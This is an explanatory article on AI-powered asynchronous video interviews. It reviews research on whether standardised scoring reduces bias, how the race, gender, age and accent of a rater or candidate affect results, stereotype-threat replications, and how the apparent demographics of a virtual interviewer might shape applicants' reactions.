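# Bias in AI-powered asynchronous video interviews: how the demographics of interviewer and candidate shape the applicant's experience

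## What is an AI-powered asynchronous video interview, and how is it meant to reduce bias?

An asynchronous video interview (AVI) is a job interview in which the candidate records answers to set questions with no live interviewer, and a person or software assesses the recording later. Vendors began selling the format in the early 2000s, and it spread widely during the COVID-19 pandemic. Employers now use it mainly in the early rounds of hiring, to narrow a large pool of applicants to the few whom a person will meet. An AVI is "AI-powered" if software does part of an interviewer's work, such as asking the questions or scoring the answers.

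Much of the appeal of AVIs is practical. They are easy to schedule and the interviewer doesn't have to attend, as Orji (2025) notes in *How asynchronous video interview design features influence interviewees’ experience*. Employers also hope AVIs will make decisions fairer. Human interviewers often trust their intuition and judge applicants quickly, on cues as slight as tone of voice. A process that treats every applicant alike should leave less room for such judgments. How much it reduces bias depends on which parts of the interview the software has taken over and how bias is defined.

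### From invitation to shortlist

Suppose a woman called Rosa applies for a customer-support job. Her interview follows the procedure used in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with real applicants for technology jobs in the United States. The experiment ran on a commercial platform that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used at the time.

Rosa learns by email that she has passed the initial screening, how long the interview will take, and whether AI or the hiring team will assess her answers. She starts the interview when it suits her by clicking a link. For each of the five questions, she has one minute to practise and then up to two minutes to record her answer. Nearly all the questions are about things she has done, such as a time she felt overwhelmed, a time she had to change course halfway through an assignment, or a relationship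 she built well. No interviewer is there to react to her answers or ask follow-up questions.

To score the interview, software transcribes Rosa's speech and passes only the text to a language model, which converts it into numerical features. A second model converts those features into ratings from 0 to 5. It was trained on more than 125,000 earlier interviews, each scored by two or three expert raters. Every answer gets one rating for communication and another for the competency behind the question, such as composure or adaptability, and Rosa's final score is the average. A recruiter can then rank the candidates by score and invite the highest scorers to the next round. If the employer had chosen human assessment instead, a rater would have watched the same recordings and filled in the same scoring guide.

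Another employer might have set up Rosa's interview differently. *How asynchronous video interviews are used in practice* (2022) examined which settings employers choose, using more than 2.5 million recorded responses from one Australian vendor. Orji gave people one, three or five minutes per answer, and they performed best with three. Rosa's two-minute limit may therefore have slightly hurt her performance.

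### What the AI does, and what it leaves to people

In an interview, AI can present the questions, choose follow-up questions based on the candidate's answers, and score the answers. The term "AI interview" can refer to a product that does any one of these jobs or several.

An interview can present its questions without AI, either as text or as a video clip of a real employee. Some systems use a virtual interviewer, a computer-generated person who asks the questions on screen. Here, "avatar" means only that person's visible appearance. A virtual interviewer may have nothing to do with the scoring. Rosa's interview had no virtual interviewer, but software scored her answers.

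Software that chooses follow-up questions has to respond while the candidate is still there, which makes the interview live rather than asynchronous. In a live AI interview, the software talks with the candidate by voice or through an on-screen character. *The Rise of the AI Interviewers* (2026), by Roy Maurer for SHRM, the American human-resources association, describes products that ask follow-ups suited to the answer, rephrase a confusing question, or switch languages mid-conversation.

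| Format | Who asks | Follow-up questions | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live video call | A person, in real time | Yes, unless the employer rules them out | The interviewer or a panel |
| AVI with human raters | Text, a recorded clip or a virtual interviewer | None | People, later |
| AVI with scoring software | Text, a recorded clip or a virtual interviewer | None | Software, sometimes with a recruiter checking |
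| Live AI interview | Software, in real time | Usually, adapted to the answers | Software, people or both |

Some research systems combine features of these formats. In a study of AVIs, *The interviewer is a machine!*, Kleinlogel, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 299 people in Switzerland and India to different formats, including a face-to-face interview and a video interview with an avatar, which looks like a conversation. Candidates also confuse the formats. Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026), in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, studied 18,285 Reddit entries about asynchronous AI interviews and spoke to 17 people at length. Many applicants had expected something like a conversation, because they were used to chatbots and employers' wording encouraged the idea, but they got a rigid script. Results from one format may therefore not apply to another, so it is worth checking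 which format the candidates in a study faced.

Virtual interviewers are also rarer in hiring than in research. Maurer reports limited uptake and quotes the co-founder of one vendor, Tenzo AI, who says that candidates' satisfaction fell when the company tried avatars, and that avatars cost much more. This is one company's account of its own product, although the company is arguing against a feature it could have sold.

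### How many employers use them

Good figures are scarce because most come from companies that sell the software. The best recent ones are British. *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (Lai and Hooley, 2025) covered members of the Institute of Student Employers in the 2024/25 hiring season. Of the 124 employers who answered on selection methods, 52% used recorded video interviews. Among those users, 73% left the process entirely to people, 21% combined people with some kind of automated system, 3% relied on AI alone, and 3% relied on simple automation, which follows preset rules and does not learn from data. These figures suggest that about one employer in seven had any automation in its recorded interviews, and for some of those it may not have been AI.

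So in this survey, a person typically watched the recorded interview. That may change, as 62% of employers expect to use AI in recruitment within five years, according to the Institute of Student Employers' *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025). In the same survey, 67% named potential bias in AI decisions as a drawback, which fits poorly with the idea of AI as a remedy for bias.

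There is no equally precise number for the United States. SHRM surveyed 1,908 human-resources professionals in December 2025 and found that 27% of their organisations used AI in recruiting, mostly for routine tasks such as reading résumés and scheduling interviews. The survey has no separate figure for AI that conducts or scores interviews. Maurer's sources say demand for live AI interviews is strongest in high-volume hiring, which would include customer-support jobs like Rosa's. Surveys of graduate recruiters, or of all employers together, may therefore understate how likely applicants for these jobs are to face an AI interview.

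### Three meanings of bias

Arguments about these systems often go wrong because people use "bias" to mean three different things. Biased treatment means that the process treats a person differently because of their group. For example, the same answer scores lower when a woman gives it than when a man does. Unequal outcomes are differences in the rates at which groups are selected, whatever the cause. Specialists call a markedly lower selection rate for a protected group adverse impact, whether or not anyone intended it. Perceived bias is a candidate's belief that the process was slanted against people like them.

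Unequal outcomes and biased treatment can occur separately. Say 100 men and 100 women record answers for Rosa's job, and the software shortlists 30 of the men and 20 of the women. The men had spent longer in call centres and gave more detailed examples, and the software would have given any transcript the same score whether it came from a man or a woman. The outcomes are unequal, but the treatment is not biased in the sense above, though it is fair to ask the employer whether the job really needs call-centre experience. Now suppose a human rater at a second employer takes half a point off every woman's answers. The women in this pool are stronger candidates, so 25 of each sex are shortlisted, and counting the shortlist would not reveal the biased treatment.

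Candidates' beliefs may not match either pattern. The women at the second employer may have found the interview pleasant and suspect no bias. A man rejected by the first employer may blame the female virtual interviewer, which asked the questions but didn't score his answers.

### The evidence from structured interviews

The best support for the fairness argument comes from research that predates the software. Since the 1980s, psychologists have compared interviews by their degree of structure, meaning how far the employer standardises the questions and the scoring. In a fully structured interview, the questions come from an analysis of the job, every candidate gets the same ones in the same order, the interviewer probes little or not at all, and raters score each answer on a scale that describes each level. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer talks about whatever seems useful and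 forms an overall view.

Researchers judge an interview by its predictive validity, the correlation between interview scores and later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores predict nothing, and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. Orji cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Sackett and colleagues, which pools many earlier studies and puts unstructured interviews at .19 and structured ones at .42. Squaring these correlations shows that unstructured interview scores account for about 4% of the variation in performance, and structured interview scores for about 18%. Structured interviews still leave most of the variation unexplained, as do most selection methods, but they predict performance much better than unstructured ones.

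A 1994 analysis by Huffcutt and Arthur sorted interviews into four levels of structure and found that validity hardly rose between the third and fourth, from .56 to .57. An AVI with fixed questions and a fixed scoring guide is at the fourth level. Any employer who stopped improvising interviews could therefore get most of the benefit, with or without AI.

The difficulty is getting interviewers to structure their interviews willingly. Orji reports that 75% of interviewers describe their own interviews as fairly structured, though these interviews often would not meet the research criteria. An AVI platform gives every candidate the same questions, whatever the recruiter prefers. This seems to me the strongest part of the case for the format, though I have one reservation.

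 The correlations measure how well interviews predict performance, and an interview can predict better on average while still treating some group unfairly.

### The case for less bias, step by step

The argument has five steps, and each one goes after a different human failing.

Asking every candidate the same questions prevents an interviewer from giving an easy opening to a candidate they like and grilling the next, which would make the answers hard to compare. Human raters can still see candidates' faces, however, and Orji notes that first impressions and appearance still affect ratings in AVIs. The questions themselves can also favour some candidates, as a question about a past job favours people who have had one. Live AI interviews lose some of this consistency when candidates get different follow-up questions. Shehzad Karkhanawala of the vendor Joveo tells SHRM that such systems still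 apply the same structured rubric to everyone, but this standardises the scoring, not the questions.

Removing live rapport is meant to keep an interviewer's liking for a candidate from influencing the rest of the interview. Early impressions affect later ratings and even job offers. Candidates know this and practise impression management, which means trying to influence how others see them, for example by smiling, stressing their strengths or praising the company. Without a live interviewer, they can't win anyone over with small talk. But raters can still form first impressions from a recording, and candidates still adapt to what they can tell about their audience. Orji had 160 people record a mock interview for a job at a sustainability-minded firm. Half saw only the evaluator's name, and half saw a LinkedIn profile with photographs and a post about wind turbines. The second group reported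 more ingratiation, meaning efforts to be liked, but no difference in self-promotion. Removing the live interviewer also has a drawback, because people tell a story better when a listener nods along.

Raters can also introduce bias by shifting their standards, forgiving a vague answer from one person and marking it down in another. A shared rubric, the written guide to what each rating means, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The professional raters whom Avery and colleagues hired all used the platform's rubric. Their scores for 100 candidates whom all four had rated correlated at .66, which is decent agreement, but a candidate's score still depended partly on who rated them. The raters also tended to let the first answer influence their ratings of later ones, and to give scores that were close together. The software judged the answers more independently and spread its scores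 more widely. But a rubric doesn't guarantee fair scores. Scoring software that learned from human ratings may have learned the raters' preferences along with their expertise, and it will then apply those preferences consistently to every candidate.

Scoring from a transcript goes further, since it removes the candidate's face, clothes, accent and bedroom background, so the rater cannot react to them. But the words still carry social information. A candidate may, for example, mention a women's football team or use the phrasing of someone who learned English late. The software also has to transcribe the speech before scoring it, and any transcription error carries over into the rating. Sakib and colleagues note that many platforms also assess facial expressions and tone of voice, which brings back much of what a transcript leaves out. A recruiter who plays the video before deciding is also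 exposed to these cues.

Fatigue is the simplest of the five. Avery and colleagues found that the human raters' scores varied systematically over the working day, as did how well those scores predicted candidates' later success in the labour market. The software's scores stayed stable, but stable scores can still be flawed. A tired rater may be unfair to the candidates assessed late in the day, whereas a flaw in scoring software reaches every applicant at every employer that uses it. Only testing the scores can show whether such a flaw exists.

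Buying an AVI does not by itself give an employer all five steps. In the British survey, nearly three quarters of users relied on people alone to run the process. Their candidates got the same questions, no live rapport and perhaps a common rubric, if the employer required one, but the raters still saw candidates' faces, heard their accents and got tired.

### How candidates experience the process

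Applicant reactions are what candidates think, feel and do in response to a selection procedure. Fairness is a large part of these reactions, and researchers divide it into procedural and distributive justice. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of the process, such as whether Rosa felt she had a proper chance to show what she could do. Distributive justice is the perceived fairness of the outcome, such as whether she thinks she deserved her rejection. She may think the process was unfair but the outcome was fair, or the reverse.

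Standardised, structured interviews may lower candidates' satisfaction and their sense of procedural justice, even as they improve prediction, according to a 2014 review by Levashina and colleagues, which Orji summarises. AVIs also have low social presence, meaning that candidates facing a countdown timer have little sense of dealing with another social being. Candidates often find AVIs more impersonal, more stressful and less fair than live formats. In *Reactions to asynchronous video interviews*, Tilston, Krings and colleagues (2024) also describe reactions as generally more negative than to traditional interviews, but stress that designs differ widely. A virtual interviewer is one attempt to restore some social presence, but it also has an apparent race and gender.

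Jake Paul, an analyst at the research firm Kyle & Co, offered a more positive view, telling SHRM that candidates' experience of AI interviewers is "quite good across the board". He was speaking of the newer conversational products, while most of the academic findings concern one-way recordings, so his account and the more negative one could both be right. He cited no published data on candidates.

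Candidates' reactions can affect who gets hired even when they don't change anyone's score, because a candidate who is put off by the invitation may never record an answer. Orji reports that candidates who think they did badly in an AVI do not consistently get lower ratings. Candidates also say they feel more stressed in AVIs than in face-to-face interviews, though observers often see less stress.

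## Which differences between a candidate and a human interviewer matter?

When people assess a recorded interview, the candidate's result may depend on who watches it. A common claim is that candidates do worse when the interviewer differs from them in race, gender or age. For example, *Hi. I'm Molly, Your Virtual Interviewer!* (Biswas, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces an experiment on virtual interviewers by citing research on how "demographic congruence" affects applicants' perceptions and strategies. It also says that job applicants experience stereotype threat, a proposed drop in performance caused by worry about confirming a stereotype of one's group.

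In carefully structured interviews, candidates get almost the same ratings whether or not the interviewer shares their race or gender. Smaller studies have found that interviewers favor candidates of their own race, with some effects of moderate size, while a few studies of race and gender have found the opposite. The evidence on how these differences affect candidates' feelings and behavior is patchier.

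### Similarity effects and shared bias

Say Rosa, the customer-support applicant, gets 3.0 out of 5 from a male rater, and a man whose answers were just as good gets 3.5. It looks as if Rosa lost half a point because the rater was a man. But a female rater might have given the same two scores, and then the cause would be a bias that men and women share. These invented scores show the two cases:

| | Male rater | Female rater |
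|---|---|---|
| Shared bias: the man's score | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Shared bias: Rosa's score | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Similarity effect: the man's score | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Similarity effect: Rosa's score | 3.0 | 3.5 |

If all raters share a bias against Rosa, giving her a female rater would not help. In a similarity effect, raters favour their own group, so a female rater would be better for Rosa and worse for the man. Researchers who study only male raters cannot tell these two cases apart, because they see only the first column of scores, which is the same in both. Some raters may also be more generous to everybody. Then it matters who assesses Rosa, but her own gender does not change the effect.

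To separate these possibilities, researchers need candidates and interviewers from both groups. They then test whether the gap between the two groups of candidates changes with the interviewer's group, which is called an interaction.

Researchers usually report the size of an effect in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how spread out scores are. By convention, 0.2 to 0.49 SD is small and 0.5 to 0.79 is medium. A small effect can still keep people from getting jobs. If an employer shortlists the top fifth of applicants and scores follow a bell curve, taking 0.2 SD off a typical applicant's score cuts their chance of being shortlisted from 20% to about 15%. Taking off 0.02 SD lowers it by about half a percentage point.

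### Why similarity might matter

*Are Highly Structured Job Interviews Resistant to Demographic Similarity Effects?* (McCarthy, Van Iddekinge and Campion, 2010) describes two theories of why interviewers might favour people like themselves. One of them, similarity-attraction theory, holds that we like people who resemble us. According to this theory, an interviewer who shares a candidate's race assumes that they also share attitudes and values, likes the candidate more, and gives a higher rating. Because the interviewer is using race to guess at attitudes and values, the effect should fade as they learn what the candidate is actually like.

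Some evidence suggests that differences in attitudes and interests matter more than demographic ones. A 2002 review by Posthuma, Morgeson and Campion, summarised in the course notes *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, found that demographic similarity had small and inconsistent effects on ratings. But interviewers liked applicants better and rated them as more competent when the two had similar attitudes. Rivera's *Hiring as Cultural Matching* points out that shared tastes, experiences and leisure pursuits also attract people to each other. A white interviewer who rows may therefore warm to a Black candidate who rows more than to a white candidate who doesn't.

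According to social identity theory, people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to, and thinking well of the group helps them think well of themselves. The theory therefore predicts that interviewers will favour candidates from their own group, even those with whom they have nothing else in common. The effect should be stronger when something in the situation reminds interviewers of the group, such as a panel visibly divided by race. Since both theories predict higher ratings for candidates from the interviewer's own group, finding such ratings does not show which theory is right.

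If stereotype threat lowers a candidate's performance, their answers are worse, and even a rater who saw only an anonymous transcript would score them lower. The first two theories predict a penalty for any candidate who differs from the interviewer, but stereotype threat arises only when the candidate fears confirming a negative stereotype.

An AVI can hide the rater's identity from the candidate. If Rosa reads her questions as text and never learns who will watch the recording, the rater's race and gender can't affect her answers, though they can still affect her score.

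### Race

McCarthy and colleagues list eight earlier studies of racial similarity and interview ratings. Five found a significant effect, which was small in three and medium in two. Most had few interviewers, and several used mock interviews.

*Effects of race on interview ratings in a situational panel interview* (Prewett-Livingston, Feild and colleagues, 1996) reports one of the medium effects, in a study of 153 police officers seeking promotion. A racially mixed panel of four rated each officer. On evenly balanced panels, Black and white interviewers each gave higher ratings to candidates of their own race. On mostly white panels, both Black and white interviewers rated white candidates higher, so having a Black interviewer did not help Black candidates. Ratings on mostly Black panels suggested a similar shift in favour of the majority race. Neither theory in its simple form explains this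 pattern, which looks more like conformity.

*Examination of Structured Interview Ratings Across Time* (McFarland et al., 2004) found something similar among 1,334 police force applicants interviewed by panels of three. Black raters favoured Black applicants over white ones only when most of the panel was Black. The largest effect, however, was that mostly white panels gave higher ratings to applicants of every race. On average, a Black applicant could expect a better score from a mostly white panel than from a mostly Black one, the reverse of what the common claim implies. The study had only 21 interviewers, so a few unusually generous or strict ones could have shaped this result.

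Sacco, Scheu and colleagues (2003), in *An Investigation of Race and Sex Similarity Effects in Interviews*, examined structured one-to-one interviews in which 708 college recruiters assessed 12,203 applicants, about 17 each. If a recruiter is generous, all 17 ratings will be high, and an analysis that treats them as independent counts one person's habit 17 times. Sacco and colleagues found no effect of racial or gender similarity when they used models that account for this grouping, but older methods gave different results on the same data. Some of the similarity effects reported in earlier, smaller studies may therefore result from the method of analysis.

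McCarthy and colleagues ran an even larger test, with 19,931 applicants for professional jobs at a US government agency. Two interviewers, randomly assigned from a group of 207, met each applicant for about an hour. They asked about qualifications, hypothetical dilemmas and past behaviour, and rated the answers on seven-point scales. In comparisons of white applicants with Black, Asian and Hispanic ones, the interaction between the applicant's and the interviewer's race never exceeded 0.08 of a point, and none of the estimates differed significantly from zero.

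Before adjustment, Black applicants averaged 5.57 on the questions about qualifications with Black interviewers and 5.31 with white ones, while white applicants averaged 5.14 with both. This apparent similarity effect shrinks to 0.04 of a point in the statistical model, which allows for some applicants being stronger and some interviewers more generous. Most of the raw gap therefore probably reflects which applicants the Black interviewers happened to meet. Only 273 of the ratings on these questions came from a Black interviewer assessing a Black applicant, so the test is less precise for this pairing than the large overall sample suggests. Even so, the margin of error rules out a similarity effect as large as 0.2 SD between Black and white applicants.

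McCarthy and colleagues argue that interviewers first sort a stranger by visible traits such as race, then revise that impression if they get enough relevant information about the individual. Left to themselves, people tend to stop revising too early. A structured interview would protect candidates by making interviewers continue, because they have to cover every question, take notes and follow the rating guide.

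This explanation is plausible, but the agency used no unstructured interviews, so the researchers had nothing to compare their result with. Other findings fit it loosely. In a 2007 experiment by Buckley and colleagues, 20 assessors watched videotaped answers from 73 police officers, and the racial make-up of the panel had a small effect. Each officer answered only one question, so the assessors had little information. *The effect of applicant political skill on the race dissimilarity‐recruiter recommendations relationship* suggests that racially dissimilar applicants do worse because short interviews leave more room for recruiters' biases. In *Relational demography and similarity-attraction in interview assessments and subsequent offer decisions*, Goldberg (2005) studied 311 campus interviews by 45 recruiters, who worked for different employers and interviewed in their own ways. Racial similarity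 was associated with better assessments and more job offers.

The Buckley experiment is the closest comparison for AVIs with human raters, since its assessors also watched recordings. An AVI normally has more than one question, which should help. But the government interviewers had two full days of training, took notes and worked in pairs, and an AVI platform guarantees none of this.

Racial similarity could also affect candidates without changing their scores. McCarthy and colleagues note that a diverse panel may help attract diverse applicants, even though the panel's make-up had no meaningful effect on ratings in their data. They also warn that if interviewers treat dissimilar applicants differently, those applicants may lose motivation or turn down offers. Their study did not measure either of these effects.

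### Gender

The evidence for a similarity effect is weaker for gender than for race. Of the ten earlier studies McCarthy and colleagues list, nine found no significant effect. The exception was an assessment of 1,035 candidates for sales jobs, in which the interview was only one of several exercises. One of the nine covered unstructured interviews of 400 applicants to Irish banks, so interview structure can't fully explain the lack of an effect. In the government interviews, the interaction between the applicant's and interviewer's gender was about 0.01 of a point. Women scored slightly higher than men, by 0.03 to 0.04 SD, regardless of the interviewer's gender.

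It is risky to rely heavily on Goldberg's campus study, at least for gender, because published accounts of its findings conflict. McCarthy and colleagues list it as showing no significant effect of gender similarity, but a published digest of the paper reports that a difference in gender affected assessments. The digest also attributes the race and gender effects to perceived similarity and attraction, whereas *The Irony of Choice in Recruitment* cites Goldberg as finding no relationship between perceived similarity and selection outcomes.

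*Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?* (Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva, 2017) uses a much larger sample, about 100,000 applications for national qualification as an associate or full professor in Italy and Spain. A lottery chose the 8,000 evaluators, so a committee's gender mix did not depend on who was applying. Italian committees judged only CVs and publications, while Spanish candidates gave oral presentations. Neither procedure is an ordinary job interview, but the lottery makes it much easier to tell whether the gender mix affected the results.

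After allowing for candidates' research records, women's success rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than men's in Italy and 1.4 points lower in Spain. Adding a woman to a five-person Italian committee widened the gap by an estimated 0.4 to 3.3 points. In Spain, where committees had seven members, estimates of the effect of adding a woman ranged from narrowing the gap by 0.5 points to widening it by 1 point.

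Some 300,000 votes from Italy help explain this. Female evaluators rated female candidates slightly higher than their male colleagues did, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Men were tougher on female candidates when a woman was on the committee. Bagues and colleagues suggest that her presence may have made the men feel free to be harsher, or made them more aware of being men. The second explanation is close to social identity theory, except that a female colleague triggered the effect. They also cite earlier research on the Spanish judiciary, in which female applicants were less likely to succeed when randomly assigned to a committee that included women. As with the police panels, the makeup of the whole group can matter more than whether one evaluator resembles the candidate.

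An interviewer's beliefs can affect how a candidate performs, not only how the candidate is rated. In *Gender biases in (inter)action* (2015), Latu, Schmid Mast and Stewart had 30 men conduct mock job interviews with 30 women. Before the interviews, the researchers measured everyone's explicit stereotypes (views people openly state) and implicit stereotypes (automatic associations, such as linking men with managerial competence). Outside judges then evaluated the women's performance.

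Female candidates with stronger implicit stereotypes about women performed worse. Male interviewers' implicit stereotypes were indirectly associated with the women's performance. Interviewers with stronger implicit stereotypes rated the women lower, the women rated themselves lower, and the judges rated their interviews as weaker. The women performed worst with interviewers who had strong implicit stereotypes but weak explicit ones.

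Biswas and colleagues cite this study as evidence on demographic congruence, but it can't show the effect of congruence because in every pair a man interviewed a woman. We don't know how the same women would have done with a female interviewer. The women's own stereotypes also predicted their performance, which suggests that a female interviewer may well hold the same stereotypes. With only 30 pairs, the estimates are also rough.

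### Age

Goldberg found that similarity in age had no effect on recruiters' assessments. But the interviews took place on campus, where most applicants are young, so they provide little evidence about how a 28-year-old recruiter would assess a 58-year-old candidate.

In *Intergenerational recruiting*, Allen, Schetzsle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 176 undergraduates at two American universities who were looking for sales jobs. The students felt at a disadvantage with older recruiters. They thought it was harder to find common ground and seem credible, and felt they had to show that they were dependable, professional and energetic. These forms of impression management take effort that could otherwise go into the answers. However, the students were no less confident about getting the job.

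The survey did not measure whether older recruiters rated the students lower, and a feeling of disadvantage is weak evidence that they did. A young applicant might feel less credible because they have little experience, and a recruiter of any age might agree. Employers who marked down every inexperienced applicant would be applying the same standard to all of them, whether or not it was fair, and a younger interviewer wouldn't change that standard.

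### Accent

Structured questions alone can't keep accent out of an interview, because the rater hears it throughout the answer. 1Cademy's *Influence of Applicant Similarity and Accent in Interviews*, a summary of an introductory psychology textbook, lists regional accent among the factors unrelated to qualifications that can affect interview rankings. It gives no effect size and treats accent and similarity as separate influences.

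At least three things could lower the score of a candidate from Glasgow who applies to a London firm, and they should stay separate. Interviewers everywhere, including Glasgow, might think the accent sounds less professional, which would be a shared bias. Londoners might prefer other Londoners, which would be a similarity effect. Or a London interviewer might miss some of the words, in which case the difference in accents would lower the score even if the interviewer had no preference.

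A good test would be to record one speaker giving identical answers in two accents, play the recordings to raters from both places, and check how much each rater understood. A Glaswegian rater would help with only the second and third problems, while an accurate transcript would help with all three.

Candidates can also partly change their accent. Some will try to soften it, which is another form of impression management and another demand on their attention while they answer.

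### Does fear of a stereotype lower performance?

The classic evidence for stereotype threat comes from a 1995 experiment in which Steele and Aronson gave Black and white students questions from the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. They told some students that the questions measured verbal ability and others that the questions did not measure ability. Black students did worse when told that the questions measured verbal ability, after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores on the SAT, a college admission test (Tomeh, 2022). Because of that adjustment, the result does not show that removing the threat would make the groups' raw scores equal.

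Recent attempts to repeat such findings have mostly failed. The *Registered Replication Report* on a 2005 experiment by Johns, Schmader and Martens combined eight new runs with 1,502 participants in total. In the original experiment, which had a sample of 45, women scored 0.82 SD lower on a maths test when they heard that it measured gender differences. Among the 822 women in the replications, the effect was 0.006 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.15 SD. Women scored 0.37 SD lower than men overall, but the threatening instructions did not change the gap.

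The experiment by Alston, Darity and colleagues at a historically Black university is more relevant to interviews because it also varied who ran the session. Some students had a Black woman as the experimenter and others had a white man, whom the researchers expected to be more threatening. The experiment found no effect of stereotype threat on performance and little sign that the experimenter's identity mattered. This counts against the idea that a racial mismatch by itself makes people perform worse. But Black students at such a university may be less exposed to the stereotype in daily life, and an experimenter, unlike a job interviewer, has no job to offer.

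PsyPost's *Largest meta-analysis to date* describes a meta-analysis by Shewach and colleagues, which found that the effects of stereotype threat ranged from negligible to small. Shewach says the team accepts that stereotype threat exists but doubts that it systematically lowers scores on high-stakes ability tests. Fewer than 10% of the studies gave participants a real incentive to do well, so few tested it under the kind of pressure that applicants face.

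In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Murphy, who has studied stereotype threat for over 20 years, defends the idea by separating the experience of threat from its effect on performance. She argues that nearly everyone sometimes worries about being judged through a stereotype, but that performance should suffer only when the worry is active, the stakes are high and the task is very hard. On an easy task, people may do better because they want to prove the stereotype wrong. Murphy also cites a forthcoming meta-analysis in which the effect on women's maths scores has declined over time while effects involving race persist.

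One reader objected that this changes the standard, since the theory became famous for a finding of worse performance, and a worry that leaves performance unchanged is a different phenomenon. That objection is strong when people use stereotype threat to explain low interview scores, but weaker when the question is how the interview felt, because a candidate may worry about a stereotype throughout and still answer as well as anyone else.

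Real job interviews could meet Murphy's conditions, which many laboratory tests do not, so the failed replications don't prove that candidates are immune to stereotype threat. But they remove much of the reason for assuming that an interviewer's race or gender will make candidates perform worse. The evidence on race may become clearer with *Stereotype Threat in Black College Students Across Many Operationalizations*, a project that Forscher, Taylor and colleagues announced in 2019 to test the effect across many laboratories. Murphy, a co-author, says that what may be the largest test yet of Black students' performance is still in progress.

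## Why might the apparent race or gender of a machine interviewer matter?

A human rater who favours their own group can give other candidates lower scores. A virtual interviewer belongs to no group and often has no part in the scoring. In that case, its apparent race or gender can matter only through the candidate's reaction. The candidate might trust it less, feel less at ease, or word their answers differently. For that to happen, they would have to respond to the face and voice on the screen as they would to a person of that race or gender, even though they know it is software.

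### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that people apply the habits they learned with other people to any machine that shows social cues, such as speech. This thesis is known as "computers are social actors". Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people were polite to computers, returned their favours, applied gender stereotypes to them and identified with on-screen agents of their own ethnicity.

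Nass and Moon called these responses mindless, meaning that a cue sets off the habit and the person doesn't stop to ask whether it makes sense with a machine. They concluded that two other explanations, that people think of computers as human-like and that people choose to respond socially, could not account for the results. If they were right, reminding Rosa that she is talking to software would do little to change how she responds, because she already knows it.

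In an experiment by Nass, Moon and Green (1997), 40 people used computers with voice output. The researchers removed every hint of gender except the voice and didn't mislead anyone about where the voice came from. Participants responded in line with all three gender stereotypes the researchers tested.

These findings may be out of date, since talking computers were a novelty in 1997 and people may have learned to treat them differently. The sample of forty people was also small, about the size of the original stereotype-threat experiment, whose large effect nearly disappeared in replications. But today's virtual interviewers show far more social cues than a 1990s computer did, which could make the habits stronger. In *Perceptions of avatars depend on gender and skin color*, a press release from the Technical University of Munich, the computer scientist Enkelejda Kasneci says that people unconsciously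 react to an avatar's appearance "even when we know we're talking to a machine".

### Face, voice and name

*Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on avatars in job interviews, uses social identity theory to argue that a face, a voice or a name can each lead people to place an AI system in a social group.

A realistic face reveals the most about a machine interviewer's apparent race and gender. Skin colour, jawline and hairstyle suggest both at once, so a designer who wants to show only one will usually show the other as well. A voice can suggest gender through its pitch and region or ethnicity through its accent, even in a phone interview with no avatar. A name is easy to add and can also suggest gender. ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) reports that the staffing company PSG Global Solutions called its AI interviewer "Anna AI"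 in an experiment with applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Many applicants would expect a woman from that name alone.

An employer who drops the avatar but keeps the voice and name still gives applicants two of the three cues to the interviewer's apparent race or gender. Only plain text with no name avoids all three.

### What a match could do

Suppose Rosa's virtual interviewer looks like a woman of her own race. Researchers could expect at least three different results.

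If social habits carry over to machines, candidates should feel more at ease with an interviewer that shares their apparent race or gender. A mismatch could also make a rejection seem less fair. Lau and colleagues argue that when a system's behaviour resembles discrimination people know from offline life, they may see it as unfairness by the algorithm.

A match in race or gender between interviewer and candidate might also be irrelevant, because no human is judging the candidate. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives this view some support, citing years of studies suggesting that people may be more forthcoming about sensitive topics in automated surveys than with a human interviewer. That seems to contradict Nass, but someone could be polite to a computer and still tell it things they would hide from a person. Tourangeau (2001) pointed out that the two lines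 of research measured different things. The experiments on social responses often measured how people performed on a computer task, while the surveys asked about abortions, sexual partners and illegal drug use.

This argument is weaker in hiring, because a person often still assesses the recording and candidates may not know whether one will. Rosa can also worry about her group when no human is present. One applicant told Sakib and colleagues that masking an accent is stressful in itself, and that knowing the accent could be the biggest barrier to getting the job was even more frustrating.

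The third possibility is that a match raises Rosa's hopes, so a rejection disappoints her more. Lau and colleagues describe a similar paradox, in which designers make interfaces lifelike to build trust, but the realism can deepen disappointment and the sense of unfairness when the stakes are high and the outcome is bad. A familiar-looking face might do the same if Rosa expected more understanding from it.

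These predictions differ in how matched candidates should rate the interview's fairness, compared with mismatched ones:

| Prediction | Before the decision | After a rejection | After an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A match reassures | Fairer | Fairer | Fairer |
| A match is irrelevant | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| A match raises expectations | Fairer, or no difference | Ratings fall further than after a mismatch | No such fall |

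An experiment that ends before candidates learn the hiring decision can't show whether a matching interviewer reassures them or raises their expectations. Researchers have to survey the same candidates before and after the decision, and ideally assign offers and rejections at random, because people judge an algorithm's fairness partly by whether the outcome favored them. They also need a large sample to show that matching is irrelevant, since a small one can easily miss a real difference. As with human raters, the test must include candidates from each group to distinguish a preference for similar interviewers from a preference that everyone shares.

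A more realistic avatar could also cause unease that has little to do with anyone's race or gender. The "uncanny valley" is the hypothesis that people find almost-human figures creepy. Making an avatar more lifelike may therefore strengthen both its social cues and the discomfort it causes.

### Evidence from virtual survey interviewers

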